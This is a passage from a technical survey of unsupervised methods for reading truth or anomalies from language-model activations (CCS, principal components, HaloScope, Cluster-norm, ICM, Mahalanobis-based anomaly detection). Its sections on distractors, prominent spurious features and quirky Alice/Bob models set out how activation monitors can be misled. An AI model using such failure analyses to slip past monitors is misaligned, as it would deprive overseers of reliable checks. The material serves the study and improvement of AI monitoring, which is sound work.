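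If methods that ignore the consistency of truth do as well as one designed around it, the contrast pairs and the normalisation must be doing most of the work. Some algebra makes the similarity less surprising. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of the "yes" and "no" texts of question *i* along some direction. The top principal component is the direction that maximises

$$\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 = \sum_i \left(a_i^2 + b_i^2\right) - 2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

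The first sum is large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The second part adds to the total when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Choosing the principal component therefore favors much the same properties as CCS.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each of the two terms in the CCS loss in turn to see which matters more. They used Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which the full method was 87% to 100% accurate. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term.

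The confidence term must do more than rule out a probe that always outputs 0.5. When Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the data doesn't vary at all, accuracy with the consistency term alone still ranged only from 58% to 77%. They attribute this to directions along which activations barely vary, where every score is close to zero and every probability is close to 0.5. The probabilities for the two halves of a pair then add up to about one, whatever the halves mean. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, where consistency is less likely to be trivial.

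Their alternative measures consistency relative to the spread of the data. One version finds the unit-length direction that minimizes $\sum_i a_i b_i$, which drops the term that rewards spread for its own sake. A standard matrix calculation gives the answer directly, so the result does not depend on a random starting point, which matters on some datasets. On SNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 starting points, while the direct calculation gave 82%.

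Dropping the spread term also helps when the token changes. For simple statements about which country a city is in, the top principal component and the direct calculation were both 99% accurate at the token that gives the answer. At the full stop after it, the direct calculation was still 99% accurate, but the top principal component fell to 51%. The second component was 97% accurate there, but someone without labels couldn't have measured these accuracies to learn that it was the one to use.

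The direct calculation offers a rough check that needs no labels, because it scores every direction by how strongly the two halves of the pairs oppose each other. If the pairs isolate a single property, one direction should score far above the rest. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

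### Which end means "true"

All these methods divide questions into two groups, but none can identify which group has the answer yes. Replacing every probability *p* with 1 − *p* turns the pair 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is still 0.01, but the probe's answer changes from yes to no. The confidence term changes from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula rewards a probability near 0 and not one near 1.

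Farquhar and colleagues removed this quirk by taking the smallest of four numbers, $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, before squaring. Both versions of the pair then have the same total loss, 0.02, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, as is the numbering of the two groups in k-means.

Published accuracies depend on labels to choose the sign of the probe's direction. Burns and colleagues scored the predictions with both signs and reported the higher accuracy, and Farquhar and colleagues also used the true answers to choose. With 400 test questions, this adds only about 2 percentage points even to the accuracy of random guessing. In use, however, the wrong sign turns a probe that is right 90% of the time into one that is wrong 90% of the time.

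Burns and colleagues suggest a way to find the sign without labels. Take two statements that the probe puts in different groups. If the grouping is right, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The false group is then the one where the probe puts the "and" statement. They say only that this is possible in principle, and it requires both the model and the probe to handle compound statements.

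A simpler solution is to choose the sign using a few questions with known answers, though the procedure then needs those few labels. If a probe is right 71% of the time, a majority vote over 11 such questions gives the correct sign about 93% of the time, provided the probe is as accurate on them as on the other questions.

### HaloScope: pseudo-labels from variance

CCS needs questions with two opposing answers, and most chatbot output doesn't come in that form. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) starts from ordinary unlabeled answers, some true and some hallucinated.

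1. Record the activation at the last token of each answer and subtract the average over all answers.
2. Find the *k* perpendicular directions along which the answers vary most.
3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average along those directions.
4. Mark answers that score above a threshold *T* as hallucinated and the rest as true. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
5. Train a small neural network to reproduce the pseudo-labels, and use it on new answers.

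The score in the third step is

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of answer *i* after the subtraction, $v_j$ is one of the directions, and $\sigma_j$ measures how much the answers vary along it. Because of the square, it makes no difference on which side of the average an answer falls. HaloScope therefore replaces the sign problem with an assumption, that answers far from the average are the hallucinated ones. Du and colleagues justify it by supposing that most answers are true, so the average lies close to them.

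The share of false answers can determine which group scores higher. Suppose the true and false answers form two equally tight groups, 3 units apart along a single direction. If a third of the answers are false, the average lies 1 unit from the true group and 2 units from the false one, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. If half are false, both squared distances are 2.25 and the score cannot separate the groups. If two thirds are false, the true answers score higher, and HaloScope would train its classifier on reversed labels. An operator who doesn't know the error rate can't tell which case applies.

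The assumption seems to have held well enough in the published tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.79 with Llama 2 7B, close to the 0.81 of a classifier trained on true labels. CCS reached 0.61, or 0.68 when Du and colleagues fitted it to the model's own answers instead of human-written ones. On three other question sets, HaloScope scored between 0.76 and 0.94. The TruthfulQA test had only about 200 questions, and a different random split lowered HaloScope's score to 0.76, so the small gap between HaloScope and the supervised classifier is uncertain.

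HaloScope depends on labels more than its training procedure suggests. Du and colleagues used a validation set of 100 questions from each dataset to choose the layer, the number of directions *k* and the threshold *T*. They presumably compared the settings using the reference answers, since they could not otherwise measure which setting detected hallucinations best. The choice of layer had a large effect. Adding up the scores from all layers instead of using the best one lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.79 to 0.66.

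Du and colleagues also used labels to choose which part of a layer to read. For OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, they compared three parts by AUROC, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, and used the best one for that model's main results. Someone with no checked answers could still run HaloScope, but would have to guess these settings and should not expect the published accuracy.

### Stating the property in words

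Variance and consistency don't specify which property a direction should follow. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, specify it in plain language. They put the same instruction in front of every input, such as a request to decide whether a prompt is malicious, and measure how the activation changes:

$$\Delta(p) = m(Q \,\|\, p) - m(p)$$

Here *p* is the input, *Q* is the instruction, $Q \,\|\, p$ is the two joined together, and *m* is the final-layer activation at the last token. The method splits the inputs by whether the model is more likely to answer "yes" or "no" to the instruction, then subtracts one group's average from the other's to get a direction. A person writes the instruction, but no one labels any examples. The sign of the direction is known in advance because "yes" has a known meaning.

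In a task other than monitoring, LeVi and colleagues tried to predict which of six datasets would most improve a prompt injection detector if added to its training data. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. A combination of three similarity scores, computed from activations read with the instruction, picked the best dataset in 18 of 19 trials (94.7%).

However, this combination could be computed in only 19 of the experiment's 50 trials, and LeVi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it by its results on those same trials. Eight ways of reading the activations and eight measures of similarity give 41,664 possible combinations of three scores. On all 50 trials, the best pair of scores was right 62% of the time, compared with 17% for chance. The best single score was right 52% of the time, and it used ordinary activations without any instruction. The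 advantage of the instruction is therefore five trials out of 50, and the best pair was also chosen after the results were known.

Predicting the model's verdict on inputs left out of training is a more relevant test for monitoring. LeVi and colleagues trained classifiers to do this from activations, with and without the instruction in front of the input. For the question of whether an object can be found in the desert, the instruction raised the AUROC on Gemma 2 9B from 0.86 to 0.96, although the test had only 80 objects. On about 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets, some harmless and some containing attacks, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.62 to 0.66 on Gemma. The scores on these prompts are weak, even for predicting the model's own replies.

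The model's verdict was also unreliable on the attacks, contradicting the dataset's label on 951 prompts for Llama and 979 for Gemma, more than half in both cases. On these prompts, the classifier agreed with the model 69.3% of the time for Llama and 73.7% for Gemma. LeVi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method detects the model's judgement rather than the dataset's labels, as they intended. Some of the agreement may have a simpler explanation. When Llama judged a prompt harmless, the classifier did too about three quarters of the time. If most of the disagreements with the dataset's labels were attacks that the model had missed, even a weak classifier would agree with the model around 70% of the time.

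Either way, a monitor built like this would tend to miss attacks that the model itself fails to recognise. An operator who only wants the model's verdict can get it by asking the model, without looking at activations.

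## Why these methods find the most prominent feature

Researchers use CCS, the top principal component and k-means to sort questions into two groups, hoping that the right answer is yes in one group and no in the other. Farquhar and colleagues proved that other ways of sorting the questions can reach an equally low CCS loss. They also ran experiments in which all three methods sorted the questions by the most prominent feature, the property that accounts for most of the variation in the activations, even when that property had nothing to do with the answers.

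### Two theorems about the CCS loss

The first theorem covers any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. Now take a probe that gives the "yes" text of each question a probability of *h* and the "no" text a probability of 1 − *h*. The two terms of the loss become

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

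The second term is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to each question is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*. For the animal property, it answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" with full confidence and perfect consistency. Reversing the sign turns both answers into no, so one answer is wrong either way. A real probe's probabilities can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them, so its loss would be slightly above zero.

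The second theorem starts from any existing probe and any list of yes-no answers, right or wrong. It constructs a new probe that gives the listed answers at exactly the same loss:

1. Compare the old probe's answer to each question with the listed one.
2. If they agree, keep both probabilities for that question.
3. If they differ, replace $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$.

The replacement reverses the answer, except in an exact tie at 0.5. It leaves the consistency term unchanged, because

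$$\left[(1 - p^+) - p^-\right]^2 = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

Farquhar and colleagues' corrected confidence term stays the same too, because the replacement only reorders the four numbers from which it takes the smallest.

Reversing every answer in this way is the sign problem again. The theorem shows that the loss also stays the same when only some answers are reversed. For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and each has a probe with the same loss as the original, so a low loss is no evidence that the answers are true.

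### When a linear probe can fit anything

Farquhar and colleagues concede that the theorems prove only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to produce a given list of answers. Even if it can, training may never find the parameters that do so.

Whether a probe can give every activation a chosen score depends mostly on how many activations it has to fit. Each activation adds one equation, and each of the probe's weights is an unknown. The equations always have a solution if there are at least as many weights as activations and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Normalisation makes the activations in each half sum to zero, so the scores in each half must also sum to zero. Giving the rarer answer larger scores achieves this, as long as some questions have the property and others lack it.

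In the original CCS experiments, a typical dataset supplied 600 questions for fitting, which gave 1,200 activations per prompt wording. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe could almost certainly fit any property to those questions, even labels assigned by coin flip. UnifiedQA's activations have only 1,024 numbers, so a probe on that model isn't assured of such a fit.

A probe that had fitted coin flips would fail on new questions, and *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) found signs of overfitting in practice. On questions left out of training, trained probes sometimes had a higher CCS loss than a useless probe that outputs 0.4 for every text, which has a loss of 0.2. This happened because the trained probes often rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because they were usually more confident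 about the text they rated correctly.

If many linear probes fit equally well, the details of training determine which one CCS finds. Farquhar and colleagues list the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model as possible influences, and point out that there is no argument that any of these will lead CCS to knowledge. In plain gradient descent, for example, each step adds a weighted sum of activations to the weights, so the weights grow fastest along directions in which the activations are large. After normalisation, those are the directions with the most variance.

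### A 75% detector that ignores the truth

The top principal component is by definition the direction of greatest variance, so a small example can show what happens when another feature varies more than truth. Suppose the difference between the two activations in a pair depends on truth and on the tone of the question. Truth moves the difference 1 unit along one direction, forwards if the answer is yes and backwards if it is no. Tone moves it 2 units along a perpendicular direction, forwards if the user sounds confident and backwards if the user sounds unsure. Half the answers are yes, half the users sound confident, and the correlation between the two is 0.5, so 75% of questions pair yes with a confident tone or no with an unsure one.

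The variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. The top principal component is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

which puts a weight of 0.29 on truth and 0.96 on tone. The scores are then:

| Right answer | User sounds | Share of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Confident | 37.5% | 2.20 |
| Yes | Unsure | 12.5% | −1.62 |
| No | Confident | 12.5% | 1.62 |
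| No | Unsure | 37.5% | −2.20 |

The sign of the score follows the user's tone in every row, so the direction is a spurious proxy. Checking the two groups against the right answers would still give an accuracy of 75%, which is higher than the 71% that CCS averaged in its original tests.

The second principal component sorts every question correctly. Its weights are 0.96 on truth and −0.29 on tone, so tone is too weak to change the sign. But as with the statements about cities, someone without labels would have no reason to choose this component.

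This would happen even if tone were only slightly stronger instead of twice as strong, because the sign follows the stronger property at any correlation between 0 and 1. If the strength of tone rose from just below 1 to just above it, the top component's accuracy would drop abruptly from 100% to 75%.

### Planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues planted distractors in prompts to test whether real models behave like this. They used Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, answering yes-no questions about a passage, and identifying the topic of a text. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported all the results.

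The crudest distractor was a random word. Half the prompts ended in "Banana" and half in "Shed", and both texts in a contrast pair ended in the same word. On film reviews with Chinchilla, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. The top principal component and k-means instead separated the prompts well by their final word. CCS's results depended on its starting point, and in many runs it separated the prompts perfectly by that word.

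The effect wasn't universal. When Chinchilla identified topics, the right answer remained more prominent than the random word, so the top principal component and k-means still did well. CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the random word. The effect was also weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL.

A character's opinion was a more realistic distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and the review was followed by her opinion of whether it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The final line was "I think it is" followed by one of the two labels. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but mostly failed to predict the sentiment. This happened after one mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL. In Chinchilla the problem appeared at every layer tested, so choosing another layer would not have avoided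 it.

In the third experiment, the prompt gave no opinion on the text being classified. It showed Alice naming the topics of other texts correctly, except that she gave wrong answers for companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, though the same probes did well on other topics. The top principal component and k-means mostly still predicted the right topic. However, the prompt ended with "Alice says" and a choice, so Alice's answer was arguably the correct one to predict.

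### How a word in both texts survives subtraction

In the Banana result, both texts in a pair end in the same word, and that word can survive even though subtracting one activation from the other should remove it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains that a model may represent combinations of properties as well as the properties themselves, and it cites evidence that models give such combinations their own directions.

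Suppose that one direction has the value +1 when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations:

| Added word | Text labelled "positive" | Text labelled "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The difference now depends only on the added word. Normalisation doesn't help because it subtracts each column's mean over the dataset, which is already zero.

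In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the corresponding combination is whether the label at the end matches the opinion in the middle. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probe may therefore detect only whether the prompt uses the same word twice, and not any representation of what Alice believes.

The two readings are equally bad for an operator, since neither signal predicts the right answer, but they have different implications for better methods. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of characters it simulates, because those beliefs are also consistent. A probe that detects repeated words is weak evidence for that forecast.

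The company experiment is better support, because Alice's answer doesn't appear in the final example, but it did not replicate when the Cluster-norm experiments repeated it on three smaller models. In Mistral 7B, no CCS probe reproduced Alice's wrong answers, and the top principal component identified every company text correctly. When asked directly, Mistral did give Alice's answers, and its accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. The probes therefore recovered the right answer from a model that was giving the wrong one, as Burns and colleagues designed CCS to do. The paper suggests that model size explains the discrepancy, since Chinchilla is ten times as large as Mistral 7B.

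### Prompt wording changes what is prominent

The result can change even without a planted distractor. Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts for TruthfulQA that a developer might reasonably choose. The first only asked whether an answer was true. The second began with instructions to read questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third said that a Professor Smith had been given the same instructions. With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor for the plain prompt and better for the other two, especially for the top principal component and k-means. The other models showed less systematic differences.

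*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports a similar comparison on Mistral 7B, using CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements. The top principal component was 66% accurate with the plain prompt and 79% accurate with either of the others. CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the instructions and 76% with the professor. A probe trained on labels scored 81% with all three. So the information about truth was equally available with every prompt, and the wording changed only how easily a method without labels could find it.

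Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS with those of the top principal component. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions, because they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. In every model and dataset, CCS and the principal component agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This might be only because the same questions are easy for both. But their accuracies are also close, so the simplest explanation is that they usually find much the same feature.

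### How many features look like truth?

Burns has argued that if few features are consistent in the way truth is, a little extra information should be enough to pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy a test of consistency. They report that Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee finding the feature that represents truth.

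Roger tried to count the candidate directions by fitting a CCS probe, then a second perpendicular to the first, a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to 20. With UnifiedQA and each probe used for all datasets, accuracy fell only from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and declined slightly over the full 20. Combinations of accurate directions were often accurate too, so Roger estimates that identifying the right direction would take at least 20 yes-no facts about it.

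Even probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of this accuracy comes from using the true answers to choose each probe's sign. Roger therefore recommends comparing label-free probes with random ones instead of with a 50% baseline.

One of the developers of CCS replied to the post that they had never claimed to find a unique direction. The developer argued that the 20 probes are equivalent for practical purposes if they all sort the questions into the same two groups, and pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five. Roger's probes all had high accuracy, so they must agree on most of these questions. But we can't tell from the benchmarks whether they would still agree on questions where truth and human opinion diverge.

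Another of Roger's results is less favourable to CCS. When Roger removed the single direction given by the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, the accuracy of both CCS and a probe trained on labels fell to about 50%. Removing the direction found by CCS instead had little effect. CCS had found a direction that correlates with truth but captures only part of the activations' information about it.

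### Normalising within clusters

Cluster-norm, the method that gives the paper its name, tries to remove distractors before the search for a direction starts:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. Truth should largely cancel out, since one text is true and the other false, while a word in both texts remains.
2. Group these averages with a standard clustering algorithm, which decides for itself how many clusters there are.
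3. Within each cluster, normalise the "yes" activations and the "no" activations separately.
4. Fit CCS or find the top principal component as before.

If the clusters correspond to Banana and Shed, the combined feature is constant within each cluster. Every "positive" text in the Banana cluster has the value +1, so subtracting the cluster's average removes the feature. The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral 7B.

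| Method | Random word, ordinary normalisation | Random word, Cluster-norm | Alice's opinion, ordinary normalisation | Alice's opinion, Cluster-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Probe trained with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

CCS gained more than 20 points in both cases but remained well below the probe trained with labels. The principal component gained only with the random words. Results for five other models were broadly similar, but on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, Cluster-norm made CCS worse when the prompt contained Alice's opinion. Cluster-norm didn't change the sensitivity to prompt wording, which is expected because a wording shared by every prompt doesn't divide the prompts into clusters.

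The method also has the same weakness as ordinary normalisation on unbalanced data, and the problem is worse in smaller groups. The experiments allowed clusters of as few as five pairs. Even when half of all answers are yes, five questions picked at random all have the same answer about 6% of the time. Subtracting the averages then removes truth along with the distractor. This will happen more often if a cluster forms around something that predicts the answer.

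Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-norm on a different task and found no appreciable improvement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, with a remark attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This distractor resembles Alice's opinion, so the gains on film reviews may not carry over to harder questions.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

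More recent work tries to replace simple consistency with a stronger requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It works with the model's output probabilities and not with its activations, but it faces the same question of whether the property it finds is the intended one. The search maximises

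$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I$$

where $y_i$ is the label given to example $x_i$, *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two. The search usually starts from eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if *U* rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower *U*, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the developer trains the model on the labels it has produced.

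| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human annotator per example) |

These results are strong, particularly since Wen and colleagues used the best layer and sign for CCS. But mutual predictability doesn't rule out other prominent features, although they present it as an answer to that problem. If half the examples ended in "Banana" and half in "Shed", labels based on the added word would be very easy to predict from one another. The method favours truth because the prompt asks about it and no other feature competes strongly on these benchmarks.

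Wen and colleagues showed that ICM fails when the target feature is not prominent to the model. They built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. When they told the model only to judge which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing.

Canavan and colleagues added competing features, which the benchmarks lack, and tested CCS, the top principal component and bootstrapped prompting. Bootstrapped prompting is a relative of ICM that takes less compute. The model labels examples, is given its own labels in the next prompt, and labels the examples again. The professor's remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suppose that the effect depends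 on how prominent the distractor is.

Two properties also compete in some existing datasets. LIAR is a set of political statements, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was accurate, almost every method's predictions still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. This may be partly because an 8-billion-parameter model often lacks the facts needed to check a politician's claim. That explanation is less convincing for a set of online comments, where the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Explicit language is usually plain from the text, yet the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

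In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good detector would give the opinions intermediate scores. CCS instead separated the texts by dataset, an obvious difference that doesn't help tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Combining many directions helped with some distractors. The ensembles took up to 256 random probes or principal components, reversed any that disagreed with the majority so far, and added up their scores. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that political leaning did not mislead on LIAR. No ensemble was reliable across all the tests, and a majority vote can't identify truth when most of the directions track another feature.

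Another remedy is only partly label-free because it uses labels from an easy task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to detect malicious command-line scripts. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. When at least 99% of the scripts available for training were safe, no other method exceeded 0.75. On the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the probe reached only 0.67, so the transfer from arithmetic to security seems to depend on the model.

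### Can prominence be predicted?

If the most prominent feature usually wins, measuring prominence in advance would show when a method is likely to go wrong. Some simple algebra suggests what to measure. Suppose that property A moves an activation by a vector $d_A$ when it changes from absent to present, and property B moves it by $d_B$. In the training data the two always occur together, so no label can tell them apart. The difference between the two class averages is $w = d_A + d_B$. Use *w* as the probe, and score a new text that has A but not B. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, its activation is $(d_A - d_B)/2$, and its score is

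$$\frac{1}{2}(d_A - d_B)\cdot(d_A + d_B) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|d_A\|^2 - \|d_B\|^2\right)$$

The probe tracks whichever property moves the activations further. If truth moves them by 1 unit and tone by 2, as in the earlier example, a true statement in an unsure tone scores −1.5 and the probe classifies it as false.

Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, support this rule. Researchers paired 37 properties of text and trained classifiers on data in which the two properties always went together, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested each classifier on the opposite combinations, such as Spanish prose and English code, to see which property it had learned. They gave each property a single strength, similar to a chess rating, and these strengths correctly predicted which property the classifier would learn for 96.5% of the pairs left out when estimating them. For probes,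 strength closely followed how far each property moved the average activation, and the ranking was almost the same in four other models. AI agents carried out most of this work and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so individual figures may be wrong.

This ranking is a problem for monitoring because lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest properties, while language and unusual spelling were among the strongest. Making the lies more blatant barely helped the probes. Naming the intended property in the prompt also barely helped probes that averaged over the whole passage, though it did help classifiers made by retraining the model itself.

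These classifiers were trained on labels that fitted both properties equally well. A search for the direction of greatest variance uses no labels, so it should favour strong features at least as much. An operator can measure the strength of language, formatting or length with a program that sorts texts by these properties and compares their average activations. Measuring the strength of truth in the same way requires answers already sorted into true and false.

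## Scoring departures from trusted activity

In anomaly detection, the developer collects a trusted set of examples of behaviour that someone has checked and considers normal, and records the model's activations on them. The developer then scores each new case by how far its activation departs from the trusted ones. This requires no direction for the target, and no example or advance description of the failure.

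Paul Christiano proposed applying this idea to a model's internal reasoning in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted examples, a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. A detector that looks for unusual reasons behind a prediction could raise an alarm, even though the prediction itself is the same.

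Christiano distinguishes unusual inputs from unusual processing. A model can process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally, and only abnormal processing should raise an alarm. The original plan was to find a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether it still applied, but ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation. Most experiments since have instead measured statistical distance between activations, which is far easier to compute but also flags strange inputs that the model handles normally.

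### Mahalanobis distance

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $\mu$ is the average activation in the trusted set and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, the score of a new activation *x* is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ divides each departure by the spread of the trusted data in that direction. For directions that vary independently, with departure $d_j$ and spread $s_j$ along direction *j*, the squared distance is simply

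$$D(x)^2 = \sum_j \left(\frac{d_j}{s_j}\right)^2$$

Suppose a harmless change of format, such as a switch from paragraphs to bullet points, moves the activation 2 units in a direction where the trusted data have a standard deviation of 0.5. This adds (2/0.5)² = 16 to the squared distance. A change in the model's behaviour moves the activation 3 units in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, which adds only (3/3)² = 1. If these are the only two directions and the trusted data follow a bell curve, 95% of trusted cases score below 6. An alarm set at 6 would flag the format change but usually miss the change in behaviour.

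Searching for the top principal component has the opposite bias. The variance is 9 in the behaviour direction and 0.25 in the format direction, so the top component would follow behaviour. That suits the operator here, but the Mahalanobis distance would be better if the failure were a small change in a direction that rarely varies. Neither method accounts for what the directions mean.

Real activations have thousands of directions, which can also make a change hard to detect. With 4,096 directions, the squared distance of a normal case averages 4,096 and, for bell-shaped data, typically varies by about 90 either way. Even the 16 points from the format change would be too small to notice against that variation. A change is easiest to detect when it moves the activation in many directions at once, or in a direction where the trusted data barely vary.

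### Three other scores

The Mahalanobis distance describes the trusted set as a single cloud around its average. If the trusted activations form two clusters, one for "yes" answers and one for "no", a new activation halfway between them lies close to the average and gets a low score, although no trusted activation is anywhere near it. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing how densely packed the activations are around the new case and around its *k* nearest trusted neighbours:

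$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{density}(o)}{\text{density}(x)}$$

Density is roughly one divided by the typical distance to the nearest neighbours. If the new activation is 2 units from its neighbours, and those neighbours are 0.5 units from their own, the score is about 4. A score near 1 is normal.

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to split each activation into many components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The score is the number of features that are active in the new case but never were in the trusted set. Reviewers can look up each feature that was counted, but a new topic or language also raises the score. A failure that combines familiar features in a new way does not raise it.

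Quantum entropy also uses the unlabelled test data:

1. Rescale all activations so that the trusted set has a spread of 1 in every direction.
2. Find the directions along which the rescaled test data vary most.
3. Score each test case by a blend of its Mahalanobis distance and its distance from the trusted average along the top direction.

Test data can correct the bias in the earlier example. After rescaling, the format change is a shift of 4 and the behavioural change is a shift of 1. A change that affects a share *p* of the cases adds *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared shift to the variance. If all test cases use the new format and half show the new behaviour, format adds nothing and behaviour adds 0.25, so the top direction follows behaviour. If only half the cases use the new format, format adds 4 and the top direction follows format again. Rare failures are also a problem, because even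 a shift of 4 adds only 0.016 if it affects one case in a thousand.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) tests whether a batch of prompts, rather than any single prompt, produces different activations from an attack-free reference set, and points to the features responsible.

### Quirky models and the name in the prompt

Testing an anomaly detector requires a model known to operate in two different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answers were correct when the prompt named Alice and followed a faulty rule when it named Bob. For example, when asked whether a city had more than 30,000 inhabitants, Bob answered yes if the city was in one of the ten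 most populous countries. This rule often gave the correct answer, even though it ignored the city's own population.

The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, because in practice people may be able to check only easy cases. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest questions. Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe for the answer at every layer and applied the Mahalanobis distance to the list of probe scores, one per layer, instead of to raw activations.

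The average AUROC was about 0.95 with the best probes, which were trained on labelled answers, and 0.90 with CCS probes, which need no labels. The sign problem of CCS does not matter here because reversing the sign of any number in the list leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

In an experiment by EleutherAI, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, and every prompt that the detector should flag contained Bob. EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could score perfectly just by checking which name was present, even if it had never seen Bob before. If the trusted prompts all have the same name, activations hardly vary in the direction that represents the name, so a different name can produce an enormous Mahalanobis distance.

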